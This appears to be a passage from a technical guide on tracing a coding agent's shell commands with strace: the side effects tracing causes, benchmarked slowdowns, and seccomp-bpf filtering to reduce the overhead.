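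The trace is less useful here than in the gdb example. LeakSanitizer creates its helper with the flag `CLONE_UNTRACED`, so strace does not follow the helper or log its failed attempts to attach. The log may contain a different failed `PTRACE_ATTACH`, on process 0. That call comes from an earlier check for seccomp filters that kill programs for using ptrace, and it fails without strace as well.

The hint about ptrace can also appear without strace running. A June 2026 change to LeakSanitizer's code (Collingbourne, 2026, *lsan*) documents that `ptrace_scope`, the Yama setting that restricts ptrace, has to be disabled. Collingbourne believed the setting explained a failing automated build. If the error persists without strace, the agent should check that setting next.

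The harness can turn off leak checking in a traced run by setting `LSAN_OPTIONS=detect_leaks=0`. AddressSanitizer still finds invalid memory accesses but no longer reports leaks, so an agent fixing a leak would see the test pass whether or not the fix worked. To get both a log and a leak check, the harness can run the tests twice, once under strace with leak checking off and once without strace with it on. This takes longer and works only for tests that are safe to repeat.

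### Timeouts and race conditions

strace makes a program slower without slowing the clock, so any code with a time limit can fail. Suppose a test starts a web server, waits half a second, and connects to it. The server normally needs 0.4 seconds to start and makes 20,000 system calls in that time. If tracing adds 15 microseconds per call, starting takes 0.7 seconds, and the test fails with "Connection refused". The agent may then look for a bug in the server.

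Tracing mainly delays system calls, so it also changes the order in which threads and processes do things. This affects race conditions, which are bugs that appear only when operations happen in a particular order.

Tracing can expose a race condition. Suppose two processes each check whether a lock file exists and create it if it does not. If both check before either creates the file, both continue as if they held the lock. Without tracing, the gap between the check and the creation may be only a few microseconds. strace stops the process after the check and again before the creation, which gives the other process more time to check.

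Tracing can also hide a race condition. Since strace handles stops one at a time, a bug that requires two nearly simultaneous calls may become rarer or disappear. When an agent is fixing such a bug, a test that passes under strace may still fail without it, so the agent should run the final test untraced.

strace can delay chosen system calls to help check whether a failure depends on timing. For example, `--inject=connect:delay_enter=50ms` makes every `connect` call wait 50 milliseconds before it starts. If the failure happens more often with longer delays, timing is probably involved.

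Longer timeouts prevent some false failures, but they delay the detection of programs that hang, and the harness's own time limit may need to increase too. Reducing the number of stops also helps, and it doesn't require changing the tests. *Introducing strace --seccomp-bpf* (2019) reports that the `--seccomp-bpf` option made tracing the `connect` calls of a Linux kernel build about twice as fast. Neither remedy restores the original order of events, so a race that doesn't appear in a traced run may still exist.

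### Attaching to a running service

A harness that attaches strace to a running service with `-p` can disturb the service by interrupting a system call in which it is waiting. The kernel normally restarts the call without returning an error to the program, but a few calls fail with EINTR ("Interrupted system call") instead.

The Linux manual lists two affected calls as of Linux 3.2.9 and says the list is probably incomplete. One is `epoll_wait`, which many servers use to wait for activity on their connections. The other is a `read` from inotify, which notifies programs of file changes; development servers use it to reload code after an edit. A well-written program repeats the call after the error. A program that does not expect the error may exit or stop watching for changes, and the agent would find that a server it had not touched no longer worked.

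If the harness starts the service under strace, it doesn't have to attach to a waiting process. But if the service is already running, the harness has to restart it, which closes its connections and loses any data it keeps only in memory.

### Changed parents and missing stop notifications

When a harness runs `strace make`, make's parent is strace instead of the harness. A program that looks up its parent's name or process ID may therefore behave differently. The `-D` option keeps the harness as the parent.

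`-D` may not fix a related problem with stopped processes. A shell normally receives a notification when one of its children stops, for example after Ctrl-Z. The Linux manual lists a bug, last confirmed on Linux 2.6.38, in which the tracer receives this notification but the parent doesn't. A test of job control, the shell feature for pausing and resuming programs, could wait until it timed out, so such tests are best run without strace.

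Programs can also detect tracing directly. The file `/proc/self/status` contains a line called `TracerPid`, which is 0 for an untraced process. Some commercial programs use checks like this and refuse to run under a debugger. A malicious package could do the same check and behave harmlessly under strace, so a package with a clean log may still cause harm when it runs untraced.

### Scripts without a shebang line

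Most scripts begin with a shebang line, such as `#!/bin/sh`, which specifies the program that interprets them. If a script lacks this line, the kernel cannot execute it and returns ENOEXEC. A shell responds to this error by interpreting the script itself, but strace does not. As a result, `./setup.sh` can work in a shell while `strace ./setup.sh` fails with "Exec format error". A program compiled for a different processor architecture fails with the same message, so an agent may start investigating the machine's architecture.

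The simplest remedy is to have strace run a shell, as in `strace -f bash -c './setup.sh'`. This adds only the shell's start-up calls to the trace. The log still shows a failed `execve` for the script, followed by the shell reading and interpreting it. An agent's commands normally need a shell for pipes and redirections, so the problem mainly affects harnesses that pass a program name directly to strace.

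### Separating tracing failures from genuine ones

Before rerunning a failed command, the harness can check whether its output and trace match a known problem. The same message can have another cause, though:

| What the agent sees | Evidence that strace is responsible | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| sudo prints "effective uid is not 0" | An unprivileged strace was tracing it | A `nosuid` file system, or a sandbox that sets `no_new_privs` |
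| gdb prints "Operation not permitted" | `PTRACE_TRACEME` fails with EPERM in the trace | gdb tried to attach to a process it may not trace |
| LeakSanitizer prints its ptrace hint | The test program was running under strace | `ptrace_scope` or a seccomp filter blocks ptrace |
| "Exec format error" | strace started a script without a shell | The program is for a different processor |
| A test times out | It passes consistently without strace | The machine is busy, or the program hangs |

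If the cause remains unclear and the command is safe to repeat, the harness should rerun it without strace. It should not repeat a command such as `git push`, a database migration or a deployment, because the first run may have taken effect before it failed. The trace can show how far the command got.

The second run should start from the same state as the first. If `make` fails after compiling half the files, a second `make` has less to do and may succeed for that reason alone. Using a fresh copy of the project directory avoids this, but making the copy takes time and disk space.

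When a test fails under strace, one passing rerun without strace is weak evidence that strace caused the failure, because the test may sometimes fail anyway. A test that fails 10% of the time without strace has a 90% chance of passing a single untraced rerun, whatever caused the first failure. If the runs are independent, the chance of that test passing every rerun drops below 5% only after 29 reruns. For important tests, the harness should compare several traced runs with several untraced ones.

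The log should record that the first run was traced, which strace options were used, and that the second run was not traced. Otherwise, a reviewer might assume that the first run's trace covers the changes made by the second. The harness should also include this in the result it gives the model. A short note that sudo failed under an unprivileged tracer could keep the model from trying to repair a file system that works.

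## Measured slowdown on builds and test suites

The slowdown from strace depends mostly on what the agent's command does. In tests published in 2024, a search for matching genetic sequences took 2% longer under strace, compiling with gcc took about three times as long, and a program that handles many small files took 7.5 times as long. Tracers that stop programs less often slow them less. One build tool that uses ptrace for only some calls added a median of 16% to the time of full builds.

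### strace on 18 kinds of work

*A benchmark suite and performance analysis of user-space provenance collectors* (Grayson, Aguilar and colleagues, 2024) compares tools that record which files and programs led to a result. Each tool ran on each benchmark three times, in random order, on an Intel i7-1165G7 with Linux 6.1.64. All programs shared one processor core. Very short programs ran in a loop so that the untraced version took about three seconds.

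strace logged calls that open files, query their metadata, set up connections or start processes, but not individual reads and writes. The description of its settings doesn't mention a seccomp filter, so the programs probably still stopped at every read and write.

The table gives slowdown factors for strace and three other tools that trace in a similar way, on 14 of the 18 kinds of work. CARE and ReproZip copy the files a program uses so that someone can rerun it elsewhere. rr is a record-and-replay debugger.

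| Work | strace | CARE | rr | ReproZip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic sequence search (BLAST) | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.93 | 1.08 |
| Parallel computing benchmarks (SPLASH-3) | 1.16 | 1.09 | 1.49 | 1.75 |
| Commands built into the shell, in a loop | 1.20 | 1.75 | 5.26 | 30.33 |
| Data science notebooks | 1.32 | 1.15 | 1.20 | 2.74 |
| Typesetting with LaTeX | 1.40 | 1.72 | 1.23 | 3.88 |
| Data science in Python | 1.84 | 1.85 | 2.50 | 4.46 |
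| Building packages with Spack | 2.11 | 2.19 | 6.62 | 4.59 |
| Unpacking archives | 2.14 | 1.44 | 2.95 | 2.49 |
| Checking out a repository | 2.60 | 1.71 | 2.77 | 5.28 |
| Compiling with gcc | 3.06 | 2.36 | 4.21 | 4.44 |
| Small utilities, in a loop | 3.80 | 2.18 | 14.78 | 7.97 |
| Copying files with `cp` | 4.80 | 7.41 | 3.32 | 58.91 |
| Web servers under load | 5.14 | 2.35 | 13.61 | 8.24 |
| Many small file operations (Postmark) | 7.50 | 3.31 | 3.59 | 18.33 |

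The two looped workloads are especially relevant to agents, which often write short shell loops. Under strace, the looped utilities took 3.8 times as long. They include GNU `hello`, which prints a greeting and exits, so most of its time goes into starting up. The looped built-in commands, such as `cd`, run inside the shell without starting a new program and took only 1.2 times as long. Tracing therefore slows a loop that starts `sed` once per file more than a single program that edits all the files.

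CARE had lower overhead than strace on many of these workloads, even though it also saves files. This may be because it stops programs at fewer calls, but the paper doesn't break down the difference. On `cp`, which reads a lot of data and does little else, saving a copy of every input makes CARE and ReproZip slower than strace.

The paper reports an average overhead of 66% for strace, using a geometric mean. The geometric mean of the 18 categories is about 104%. The 66% figure is consistent with an average over individual benchmarks, many of which come from lmbench, a set of small tests that strace slowed by only 3%. Neither average would predict the overhead for an agent that mostly compiles and searches code. Grayson and colleagues advise researchers to report every benchmark so that readers can choose the relevant ones.

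Small differences in these results may be noise. fsatrace, a recorder that uses a preloaded library, appeared to speed up one web client and server benchmark by 23%, but recording should not make a program faster, so strace's 33% overhead on the same benchmark is also uncertain. Three runs per combination are enough to show that gcc slows down far more than BLAST, but not to rank tools that are a few percent apart.

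Because the tests used a single core, the results also apply better to commands that do one thing at a time than to parallel builds. When many compilers stop at once, they have to wait while strace handles them one by one, and the tests don't capture that delay. The single core may also have made each stop faster, since strace and the program never had to wake each other on different cores.

Grayson and colleagues concluded that the ptrace-based collectors were too slow to leave on all the time. fsatrace was the exception, with an average overhead of about zero, but it doesn't record when processes start or which programs they exec.

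### Full builds with less frequent stops

*LaForge* (Curtsinger and Barowy, 2021) is a build tool that discovers dependencies by tracing. The user writes a script that builds the whole project. LaForge runs the script, records what every command reads and writes, and on the next build reruns only the commands that a change affects. It therefore needs much of the same information as an effect log.

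The LaForge evaluation compared builds of 14 projects using LaForge and each project's own build system, with five runs of each. The machine had an Intel i5-7600 and ran Ubuntu 20.04 with Linux 5.4. A full build with LaForge took a median of 16.1% longer, or about 1.5 seconds. Most projects had overheads between 7% and 34%. The largest increases were 38 seconds for coreutils, 58 seconds for protobuf and about six minutes for the compiler project LLVM.

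The paper describes the six-minute delay in building LLVM as a 34% overhead on a 25-minute build, but six minutes is only 24% of 25. The 25 minutes is probably the traced time, since the paper says elsewhere that a normal LLVM build takes nearly 20 minutes, and an increase from about 19 minutes to 25 would be 34%.

A plain `strace -f` would almost certainly have been slower than LaForge on the same projects, but the paper doesn't report how much. LaForge records the most common calls through a library inside the program, uses ptrace for less common ones, and has a seccomp filter that lets irrelevant calls such as `getpid` run without a stop. The comparison also includes more than the effect of tracing, because for seven of the 14 projects LaForge replaced the original build with a simplified script that skipped some of make's work. For the others, it ran the original build under tracing.

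The choice of compiler had a large effect on overhead. According to Curtsinger and Barowy, gcc makes about ten times as many system calls as clang, and the gap is even larger for short compilations. The projects with the highest overhead, autoconf and coreutils, were built with gcc, and the one with the lowest, LaForge itself, was built with clang. When Curtsinger and Barowy switched xz from gcc to clang, the traced clang build finished sooner than the untraced gcc build.

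This is partly because the `gcc` command runs other programs to do its work. For a program with three source files, it starts a compiler and an assembler for each file, then a helper called `collect2`, which starts the linker. That makes nine processes, including gcc, and each one makes system calls to load its libraries before starting its work. clang normally assembles its output without starting a separate program.

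### Recording a parallel build with rr

O'Callahan and colleagues measured a parallel build in their 2017 report on rr. They built DynamoRIO, a toolkit for modifying running programs, with `make -j8` on a quad-core Intel Skylake laptop running Fedora 23. The build took 21 seconds untraced and 7.85 times as long when rr recorded it.

A large part of that slowdown comes from rr running only one thread at a time, not from system calls. Without this restriction, rr could not replay the exact order in which threads accessed shared memory. To measure the restriction's effect, O'Callahan and colleagues also ran the build on a single core without rr, which made it 3.36 times slower. Dividing 7.85 by 3.36 leaves a factor of 2.34 for the recording itself.

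rr normally avoids many ptrace stops by handling common calls inside the program. With that feature turned off, the build took 11.32 times as long as the untraced one. Relative to the single-core build, that is a factor of 3.37:

| Configuration | Time | Relative to the parallel build | Relative to the single-core build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight parallel jobs, no recording | 21 s | 1.00 | – |
| One core, no recording | 71 s | 3.36 | 1.00 |
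| Recording with fewer stops | 165 s | 7.85 | 2.34 |
| Recording with a stop at every entry and exit | 238 s | 11.32 | 3.37 |

rr's slowdown factor of 3.37 is close to the 3.06 that Grayson and colleagues measured for gcc under strace, also on one core. The agreement is partly a coincidence, because rr does work that strace doesn't, such as saving the data that system calls return.

The build started 2,430 processes, most of them short-lived, and each made at least 80 system calls before rr's faster method could begin, for a total of at least 194,000 calls. At 15 microseconds each, which is within the range measured for plain ptrace stops, these calls would add roughly three seconds. Recording added 94 seconds to the single-core time, so most of the delay must have come from later calls and from rr's own processing.

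strace does not force programs onto one core, so the factors of 7.85 and 11.32 should not be applied to it. Compilers can still run in parallel under strace, up to the limit set by its single thread.

Coetzee, Bhaskar and Necula (2012) ran into the same limit in an earlier project at Berkeley. Their prototype, described in *A model and framework for reliable build systems*, used ptrace to find out which files each build step accessed. They report that handling every system call in one central monitor caused "crippling overhead", mainly because all ptrace messages had to be processed in sequence.

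The study gives no slowdown factor for tracing, but it reports that, with enough concurrent processes, its prototype's build of the Linux kernel "scaled to 85% the time" of a parallel make. This comparison doesn't isolate the cost of ptrace, because the prototype took its list of commands from an earlier make run and could not handle unexpected new dependencies. The study is better evidence for the location of the bottleneck than for how slow a traced build will be.

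Coetzee and colleagues also tried to avoid ptrace by rewriting programs as they loaded. This was too slow as well, because a kernel build starts an enormous number of short-lived programs, such as `cp` and `mkdir`, and they had to rewrite each one. Several recording methods, including strace, add a lot of overhead to short-lived programs.

### Test suites and scientific workflows

A test suite can spend its time computing, waiting or making system calls, and two of rr's benchmarks show how much the results can differ. One ran Firefox's HTML forms tests, which took 24 seconds untraced. The other tested how Samba, a file-sharing server, echoes network messages, and took 32 seconds untraced. Neither used multiple cores much, so running only one thread at a time, as rr does, had little effect.

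| Workload | Recording with fewer stops | Recording with a stop at every entry and exit | One core, no recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox form tests | 1.49 | 4.66 | 1.07 |
| Samba echo test | 1.57 | 2.23 | 0.95 |
| Octane JavaScript benchmark | 1.79 | 2.65 | 1.36 |

When tracing stopped the program at every system call's entry and exit, the slowdown factor for the Firefox tests was more than twice that for the Samba test. Once rr handled common calls inside the program, the two factors were almost equal. This suggests that frequent, ordinary system calls caused most of the Firefox slowdown. O'Callahan and colleagues left Firefox's test runner out of the recording, although it used about 30% of the processor time spent in ordinary program code. An agent's log would normally include the runner, so its slowdown factor could be different.

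For strace itself, Jensen, Lilholm and Marchant (2023), in *Is it feasible to identify outputs of an arbitrary process*, provide timings of scripts and of a scientific analysis. They wanted to record the output files of jobs in MEOW, a workflow manager that doesn't know in advance where a job will write. This resembles the problem with an agent's shell command. They tested strace on two laptops with Ubuntu 22.04, five times on each, and averaged the results:

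| Workload | File events | Slowdown factor |
|---|---|---|
| Bash script, 100,000 repetitions | 800,000 | 3.26 |
| Python script in two threads, one million repetitions | 8,000,000 | 4.88 |
| Scientific analysis of 15 data files | Not given | 1.24 |

The scripts were meant as worst cases. The analysis was closer to ordinary work: it processed 15 files of 1.1 megabytes and produced a Jupyter notebook for each. Its slowdown factor of 1.24 is similar to the 1.32 that Grayson and colleagues found for notebooks. After Jensen and colleagues built strace into MEOW, their workflow took about 1.3 times as long.

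They planned to keep the cost down by tracing only the creation of files, which would save little without a seccomp filter.

Witzke, Lößer and colleagues (2024) chose eBPF over ptrace for a similar purpose in *Low-level I/O Monitoring for Scientific Workflows*. They warn that sending every system call through a tracer can cause high overhead, but they did not time a ptrace version. They describe their eBPF recorder's overhead as negligible and smaller than the normal variation between runs, but give no percentage.

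Their recorder, however, can lose log entries because it lets the program continue while another process writes the log. If that process falls behind, new entries overwrite old ones, as happened on their cluster when the local disks could not keep up. With ptrace, the program has to wait for the tracer, which slows it down but prevents a busy disk from causing missing entries. Jensen and colleagues saw a similar trade-off with fanotify, a Linux interface that reports file events. It slowed the Python script by a factor of only 2.06 but missed about half of the eight million events. strace recorded all the events in their reliability test.

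### System calls per second explain most of the spread

The slowdown factor is approximately 1 plus the product of system calls per second and the added time per call, so the measured slowdowns give a rough idea of how many calls the benchmarks made. At 15 microseconds per call, a factor of 1.02 for BLAST implies about 1,300 calls per second, 3.06 for gcc implies 137,000, and 7.5 for Postmark implies 433,000. These are estimates, not counts, and the added time per call on that laptop may have been different.

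The same formula can be applied to four commands that a coding agent might run. The durations and numbers of calls below are invented for illustration, again with 15 microseconds of added time per call:

| Command | Untraced time | System calls | Calls per second | Added time | Slowdown factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiling one large, heavily optimised file | 60 s | 60,000 | 1,000 | 0.9 s | 1.015 |
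| Package test suite | 40 s | 800,000 | 20,000 | 12 s | 1.3 |
| Configure script | 20 s | 2,000,000 | 100,000 | 30 s | 2.5 |
| Searching 20,000 small files | 0.25 s | 120,000 | 480,000 | 1.8 s | 8.2 |

An optimising compiler reads its source files, then computes for a long time without making system calls. In a project with many small files, the compiler starts more often and computes for less time per run, so tracing slows the build by a larger percentage.

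A configure script checks what a computer supports before a build. It may compile dozens of tiny test programs, run them, and call utilities such as `grep` and `sed` on the results. Much like the looped utilities in Grayson and colleagues' benchmark, each of these programs has to start, load its libraries and exit, with little computing in between.

The figure for the test suite is the least certain because test suites vary widely. Tests of a mathematical library may make hardly any system calls after they start. Tests of a command-line tool may start the tool hundreds of times, and so behave more like a configure script. Tests that wait for a timer may take no longer under strace, since the timer runs at its normal speed.

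A file search has the highest slowdown factor, taking 8.2 times as long under tracing, but the agent waits less than two extra seconds. For each file, a program such as `grep` has to open the file, request information about it, read it, check for the end and close it. These calls are very fast if the kernel already has the files in memory, so the tracing stops take up most of the run time. The configure script has a much lower factor but delays the agent by 30 seconds.

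Grayson and colleagues warn against treating such calculations as exact. They grouped their benchmarks by 12 characteristics, including the rates of different types of system calls and the overhead of each recorder. They needed 14 groups, but would have expected fewer than 12 if a few simple formulas had linked the characteristics. They also found that a program whose mix of calls is the average of two other programs' mixes does not necessarily have the average of their running times.

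The formula can still distinguish a one-second delay from one of several minutes, which is often enough to decide whether to trace a command.

A developer can replace the invented numbers with real ones by timing a command without strace, then running it under `strace -f -c`, which counts system calls and prints a summary. The count may change between runs, especially if the first run leaves compiled files behind, so both runs should start from the same state.

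### From a slower command to a slower session

An agent also spends time waiting for the model to respond, and strace doesn't affect that part. Suppose commands take up a share s of a session's time and tracing makes them k times slower. If the untraced session lasts T, the commands take sT without tracing and ksT with it. The rest, (1 − s)T, stays the same. Adding the two parts and dividing by T gives:

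session slowdown factor = 1 + s(k − 1)

Here k has to be the total traced time of all the commands divided by their total untraced time, because a simple average of their slowdown factors would give a quarter-second search as much weight as a ten-minute build.

Two invented sessions, both 30 minutes long without tracing, show the effect. They use the commands from the table above.

In one session, an agent adds a small feature. It searches the files 60 times, runs the test suite four times and compiles the large file once. Without tracing, the commands take 235 seconds, so s is 0.13. Tracing adds 108 seconds to the searches, 48 to the tests and about one to the compilation, so k is 1.67. The session slows by a factor of 1.09 and takes about 32 minutes and 37 seconds. The searches account for over two-thirds of the delay, although they take only 15 seconds untraced.

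In the other session, an agent tries to get a package to build on a new system, running the configure script 20 times and the test suite 20 times. Without tracing, these commands take 20 of the session's 30 minutes, so s is 0.67. Tracing adds ten minutes to the configure runs and four to the tests, so k is 1.7 and the session takes 44 minutes, 1.47 times as long. If the agent instead spent those 20 minutes compiling with gcc, which tracing slows by a measured factor of 3.06, the session would take about 71 minutes.

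Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ActPlane*, measured a similar difference between commands and sessions. ActPlane is an eBPF system that enforces rules on agents' actions, so its percentages don't measure strace's overhead. With 32 rules loaded, it added 6.5% to the time of a Linux kernel build but only 1.9% to that of a replay of 68 recorded agent actions. They attribute the difference to the replay's pauses for the model between actions, whereas the kernel build starts processes and accesses files continuously. If the replayed commands had slowed as much as the kernel build, their share of the replay time would be 29% according to the formula. The paper does not report the actual share.

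A faster model makes the relative slowdown from tracing larger. If the model's part of the package-building session fell from ten minutes to five, the untraced session would take 25 minutes and the traced one 39. Tracing would still add 14 minutes, but the slowdown factor would rise from 1.47 to 1.56.

The formula applies when the agent waits for each command. If a build runs in the background while the model works on something else, some of the added time may not delay the session. A time limit on commands can make the delay longer than the formula predicts. With a limit of two minutes and a slowdown factor of 3.06, any command that normally takes more than about 39 seconds will exceed the limit. The agent may then poll for the result, start the command again or try a different approach, and the extra model responses can add more time than the tracing did.

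## Using seccomp filters to stop only at chosen system calls

An effect log does not need most of the system calls that a command makes. A compiler calls `read`, `fstat` and `close` on every header file, and none of these calls changes a file. Plain strace still stops the compiler twice at each one, even if `-e trace=` keeps the lines out of the log. With the option `--seccomp-bpf`, the kernel halts the program only at the calls the user chose, and the others run at almost their normal speed:

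```
strace -f --seccomp-bpf -e trace=openat,rename,unlinkat,execve,connect \
    -o trace.log bash -c '...'
```

The five calls here are only an example, and a real effect log needs more.

### How the filter chooses

Seccomp is a Linux feature that restricts which system calls a process can make. Since Linux 3.5, a process can install a seccomp filter, which the kernel runs before each of that process's system calls. Sandboxes, such as Chrome's, use these filters to block calls that a program should not need.

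The filter's return value determines what the kernel does with the call. strace needs only two of the possible values. `SECCOMP_RET_ALLOW` lets the call run without a stop, and `SECCOMP_RET_TRACE` makes the kernel halt the thread and notify its tracer. According to *Introducing strace --seccomp-bpf*, `SECCOMP_RET_TRACE` was originally for sandboxes that used a separate process to examine a call's arguments.

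For the command above, a simplified filter would be:

```
function filter(call):
    if call.arch is not 64-bit x86:   return SECCOMP_RET_TRACE
    if call.nr > highest known number: return SECCOMP_RET_TRACE
    if call.nr == 42:    return SECCOMP_RET_TRACE    # connect
    if call.nr == 59:    return SECCOMP_RET_TRACE    # execve
    if call.nr == 82:    return SECCOMP_RET_TRACE    # rename
    if call.nr == 257:   return SECCOMP_RET_TRACE    # openat
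    if call.nr == 263:   return SECCOMP_RET_TRACE    # unlinkat
    return SECCOMP_RET_ALLOW
```

The first test is necessary because 32-bit programs number their system calls differently, so a filter that checked only the number could let a file deletion through without a stop. The second test makes the kernel stop the program at calls too new for strace's table.

Chen and Chaignon's source code, *filter seccomp*, shows that strace generates a filter with a separate block of tests for each application binary interface (ABI) it supports. strace 5.16 generates two versions of the filter and installs the shorter one. One version compares the call's number with each chosen number in turn, using a single range check for consecutive numbers. The other divides the numbers into groups of 32 and uses one bit for each call.

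Some strace options add system calls to the filter. With `-Y`, which prints command names next to process IDs, the kernel also stops the traced process at calls that can change its name. With `-k`, which prints the function calls that led to each system call, the kernel also stops it at calls that change its memory layout. Both options therefore make tracing slower than stopping only at the calls listed in `-e trace=`.

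### From one chosen call to the next

When `sed -i` opens `app.conf` under a filtered strace, the sequence is:

1. sed calls `openat`. The filter returns `SECCOMP_RET_TRACE`, and the kernel halts the thread before carrying out the call. This is the seccomp-stop, and it replaces the syscall-enter-stop.
2. strace reads the call's number and arguments, then restarts the thread with `PTRACE_SYSCALL`.
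3. The kernel opens the file and halts the thread in the syscall-exit-stop, where strace reads the result.
4. strace restarts the thread with `PTRACE_CONT`. The thread then runs until the filter returns `SECCOMP_RET_TRACE` again.

strace has to use two different restart requests because a filter runs only when a call begins. It can cause a stop before `openat` but not after it, so strace needs `PTRACE_SYSCALL` to reach the exit. If it used `PTRACE_SYSCALL` in the last step too, the thread would stop at the next call whether or not the user had chosen it.

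The constructed `sed -i` trace at the start contains eight calls: three that open or rename files, and five that read, write or close them. Plain strace stops sed 16 times for these calls. A filter that selects only `openat` and `rename` reduces this to six. The log still shows the temporary file and the rename, but not the text that sed wrote.

The filter saves time only on calls that aren't chosen. A chosen call still involves two stops and four context switches, so it takes about as long as it does under plain strace.

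### The change of stop order in Linux 4.8

The sequence above applies to Linux 4.8 and later. In older versions, the kernel ran the filter before the point where it checks for a syscall-enter-stop. A tracer that used `PTRACE_SYSCALL` after the seccomp-stop therefore reached the entry of the same call, and had to use it again to reach the exit:

| | Linux 3.5 to 4.7 | Linux 4.8 and later |
|---|---|---|
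| First stop | seccomp-stop | seccomp-stop |
| After `PTRACE_SYSCALL` | syscall-enter-stop | syscall-exit-stop |
| After a second `PTRACE_SYSCALL` | syscall-exit-stop | – |
| Stops for each chosen call | 3 | 2 |

A tracer written for the newer order would produce a misleading log on an older kernel. It would mistake the syscall-enter-stop for the exit stop and read a result before the call had run. According to the Linux manual, the result register on x86 contains the error code ENOSYS at that point. The tracer would therefore log every chosen call as having failed with "Function not implemented", while the program went on changing files.

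strace avoids this by testing the kernel before it starts the command. It creates a child process with a filter that selects only `gettid`, a harmless call that returns the thread's ID, and checks the order in which the stops arrive. This is more reliable than checking the version number, because distributors sometimes add newer changes to older kernels.

### New processes start without the saving

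Every process that the command starts inherits the filter. Chaignon (2019) explains in *Introduce seccomp-assisted syscall filtering*, the patch that added the option, that strace still treats each new child as if it had no filter until the child's first seccomp-stop. Until then, the child stops at the entry and exit of every system call.

If the user has chosen `execve`, this period is usually short, because a shell's child typically makes only a few calls before it execs the requested program, and the exec produces the first seccomp-stop. A forked worker that never execs may take longer to reach a chosen call. For example, a Python test runner can fork workers that run tests without starting another program, and each worker stops at every call until it makes one that the filter selects.

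### Extending the cost model

Without a filter, strace adds N × c to a command's running time, where N is the number of system calls and c is the added time per call. With a filter, only a share f of the calls has this cost. The others cost only e, the time the kernel needs to run the filter:

added time = f·N·c + (1 − f)·N·e

Suppose a command makes 2,000,000 system calls, c is 20 microseconds, e is 0.05 microseconds, and the user has chosen 5% of the calls. These numbers are hypothetical.

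- The 100,000 chosen calls add 100,000 × 20 microseconds, or 2 seconds.
- The other 1,900,000 calls add 1,900,000 × 0.05 microseconds, or 0.095 seconds.

Tracing with the filter adds about 2.1 seconds in total, compared with 40 seconds for plain strace. If the command takes 20 seconds untraced, the filter reduces the slowdown factor from 3.0 to 1.1.

The share of chosen calls has a much larger effect than the speed of the filter:

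| Share of calls chosen | Added time |
|---|---|
| 100%, no filter | 40 s |
| 50% | 20.1 s |
| 20% | 8.1 s |
| 5% | 2.1 s |
| 1% | 0.5 s |
| Almost none | 0.1 s |

With these values, the two terms are equal when the user chooses about 0.25% of the calls. Below that, most of the added time comes from running the filter, so removing more calls from the list saves almost no time.

The value of e depends on the filter's length and on the machine, but it should be small. O'Callahan and colleagues, whose debugger rr uses a seccomp filter, call the time for running filters negligible because the kernel runs them itself and, on most architectures, translates them into native machine code. Additional filters increase e. If the agent works in a container that already has a filter, the kernel runs both for every call.

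The formula overestimates the time saved because it uses the same c for all calls, although strace spends more time on the calls it prints. The filter removes only the shorter stops, for calls that strace would not have printed.

Second, the formula leaves out the unfiltered start of each new process, which adds P × k × c, where P is the number of processes and k is the average number of unchosen calls each makes before its first seccomp-stop. If the command in the example starts 5,000 processes and k is 10, this adds another second, for a total of about 3.1 seconds. A configure script starts many tiny programs, so it will benefit a little less than a single long-running program with the same number of calls.

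Parallel builds can gain more than the formula predicts, because strace handles all stops in one thread. In the earlier example of a parallel build with 10 million calls, strace needed 100 seconds to handle them all. If only 5% of the calls cause stops, it needs 5 seconds, and the compilers spend far less time waiting for it.

### Measured gains

The published tests cover commands with very different shares of chosen calls:

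| Workload | Calls chosen | Untraced | Plain strace | With a filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel build | `connect` | 12 min 27 s | 24 min 54 s | About twice as fast as plain strace |
| File search | All calls that take a file name | 1.8 s | 54.5 s | 37.9 s |

Chaignon measured the kernel build times by running make with one job per processor. Plain strace doubled the build time, although it printed only `connect` calls, which are rare in a kernel build. The filter removed almost all of the extra twelve and a half minutes.

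On this build, even a tracer with no overhead could not have been much more than twice as fast as plain strace. Chaignon's build also spent much of its time waiting for the disk, and he expected larger gains on other workloads. But an effect log has to include the calls that open files, which are much more common in a build than `connect`, so the filter would save less time than it did in his test.

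strace's own tests include a more extreme case. Chaignon (2019), in *filter_seccomp-perf.test*, compares how many `chdir` calls a small program completes with and without the filter while strace is set to log only `fchdir`, a different call. The test fails unless the program completes at least six times as many with the filter.

Six is a minimum that the test must meet on many kinds of machine, so the usual gain is probably larger. If a `chdir` takes one microsecond untraced, c is 15 and e is 0.05, the formula predicts the program will complete about 15 times as many calls. A real command would gain less because it also spends time computing, which the filter does not speed up.

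The file search shows that a filter may save little time when the user chooses to trace common calls. The command used `find` to list files whose names end in `.mk` and `grep` to search them for a word. strace logged every call that takes a file name, which includes most of the calls that `find` makes and at least one for each file that `grep` opens. The timings come from an experimental version of strace that predates the official option.

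The filter reduced the added time by about a third, from 52.7 seconds to 36.0. The search still took 20 times as long as without tracing. If the test ran on a kernel older than 4.8, each chosen call stopped the process three times, and a current kernel would add less time. Even so, tracing will noticeably slow an agent that searches many small files unless the log leaves out the calls that only look up or read files.

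### Limits of `--seccomp-bpf`

In 2019, *Introducing strace --seccomp-bpf* described the option as experimental and suggested that it might become the default. It was still optional in the May 2026 version of *strace(1)*, and Levin's announcement of strace 7.2 in August lists no change to it. The manual describes several restrictions, most of which exist because a process cannot remove a filter after installing it.

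**The option needs `-f`.** Child processes inherit the filter. If an untraced child makes a chosen call, the kernel returns ENOSYS without running it, so a shell's children could fail to open any file. strace therefore has to trace every child. The option originally turned on `-f` by itself, but according to strace's release notes, it has had no effect without `-f` since version 5.6. If a harness omits `-f`, strace traces only the shell, without the filter's speedup.

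For the same reason, the option turns on `--kill-on-exit`. If strace ended and left the command running, every chosen call would fail from then on. The option also does not work with `-b execve` or `--syscall-limit`, because both make strace detach from processes that are still running.

An untraced child, such as the helper that LeakSanitizer creates with `CLONE_UNTRACED`, also keeps the filter, so the system calls that the filter selects fail in that child. LeakSanitizer cannot work under strace anyway, but with the filter it may fail at an earlier step and print a different message. A harness that checks for the usual hint about ptrace may therefore not find it.

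The option does not work on processes that are already running, because Linux has no way for strace to install a filter in them. To trace a development server with a filter, the harness has to start the server under strace instead of attaching with `-p`.

If strace cannot set up the seccomp filter, it still runs the command but stops at every system call. The manual gives three possible reasons: the filter would be too large, the kernel does not support seccomp, or strace is itself being traced. Filter size is limited partly because a jump in the filter language can skip at most 255 instructions.

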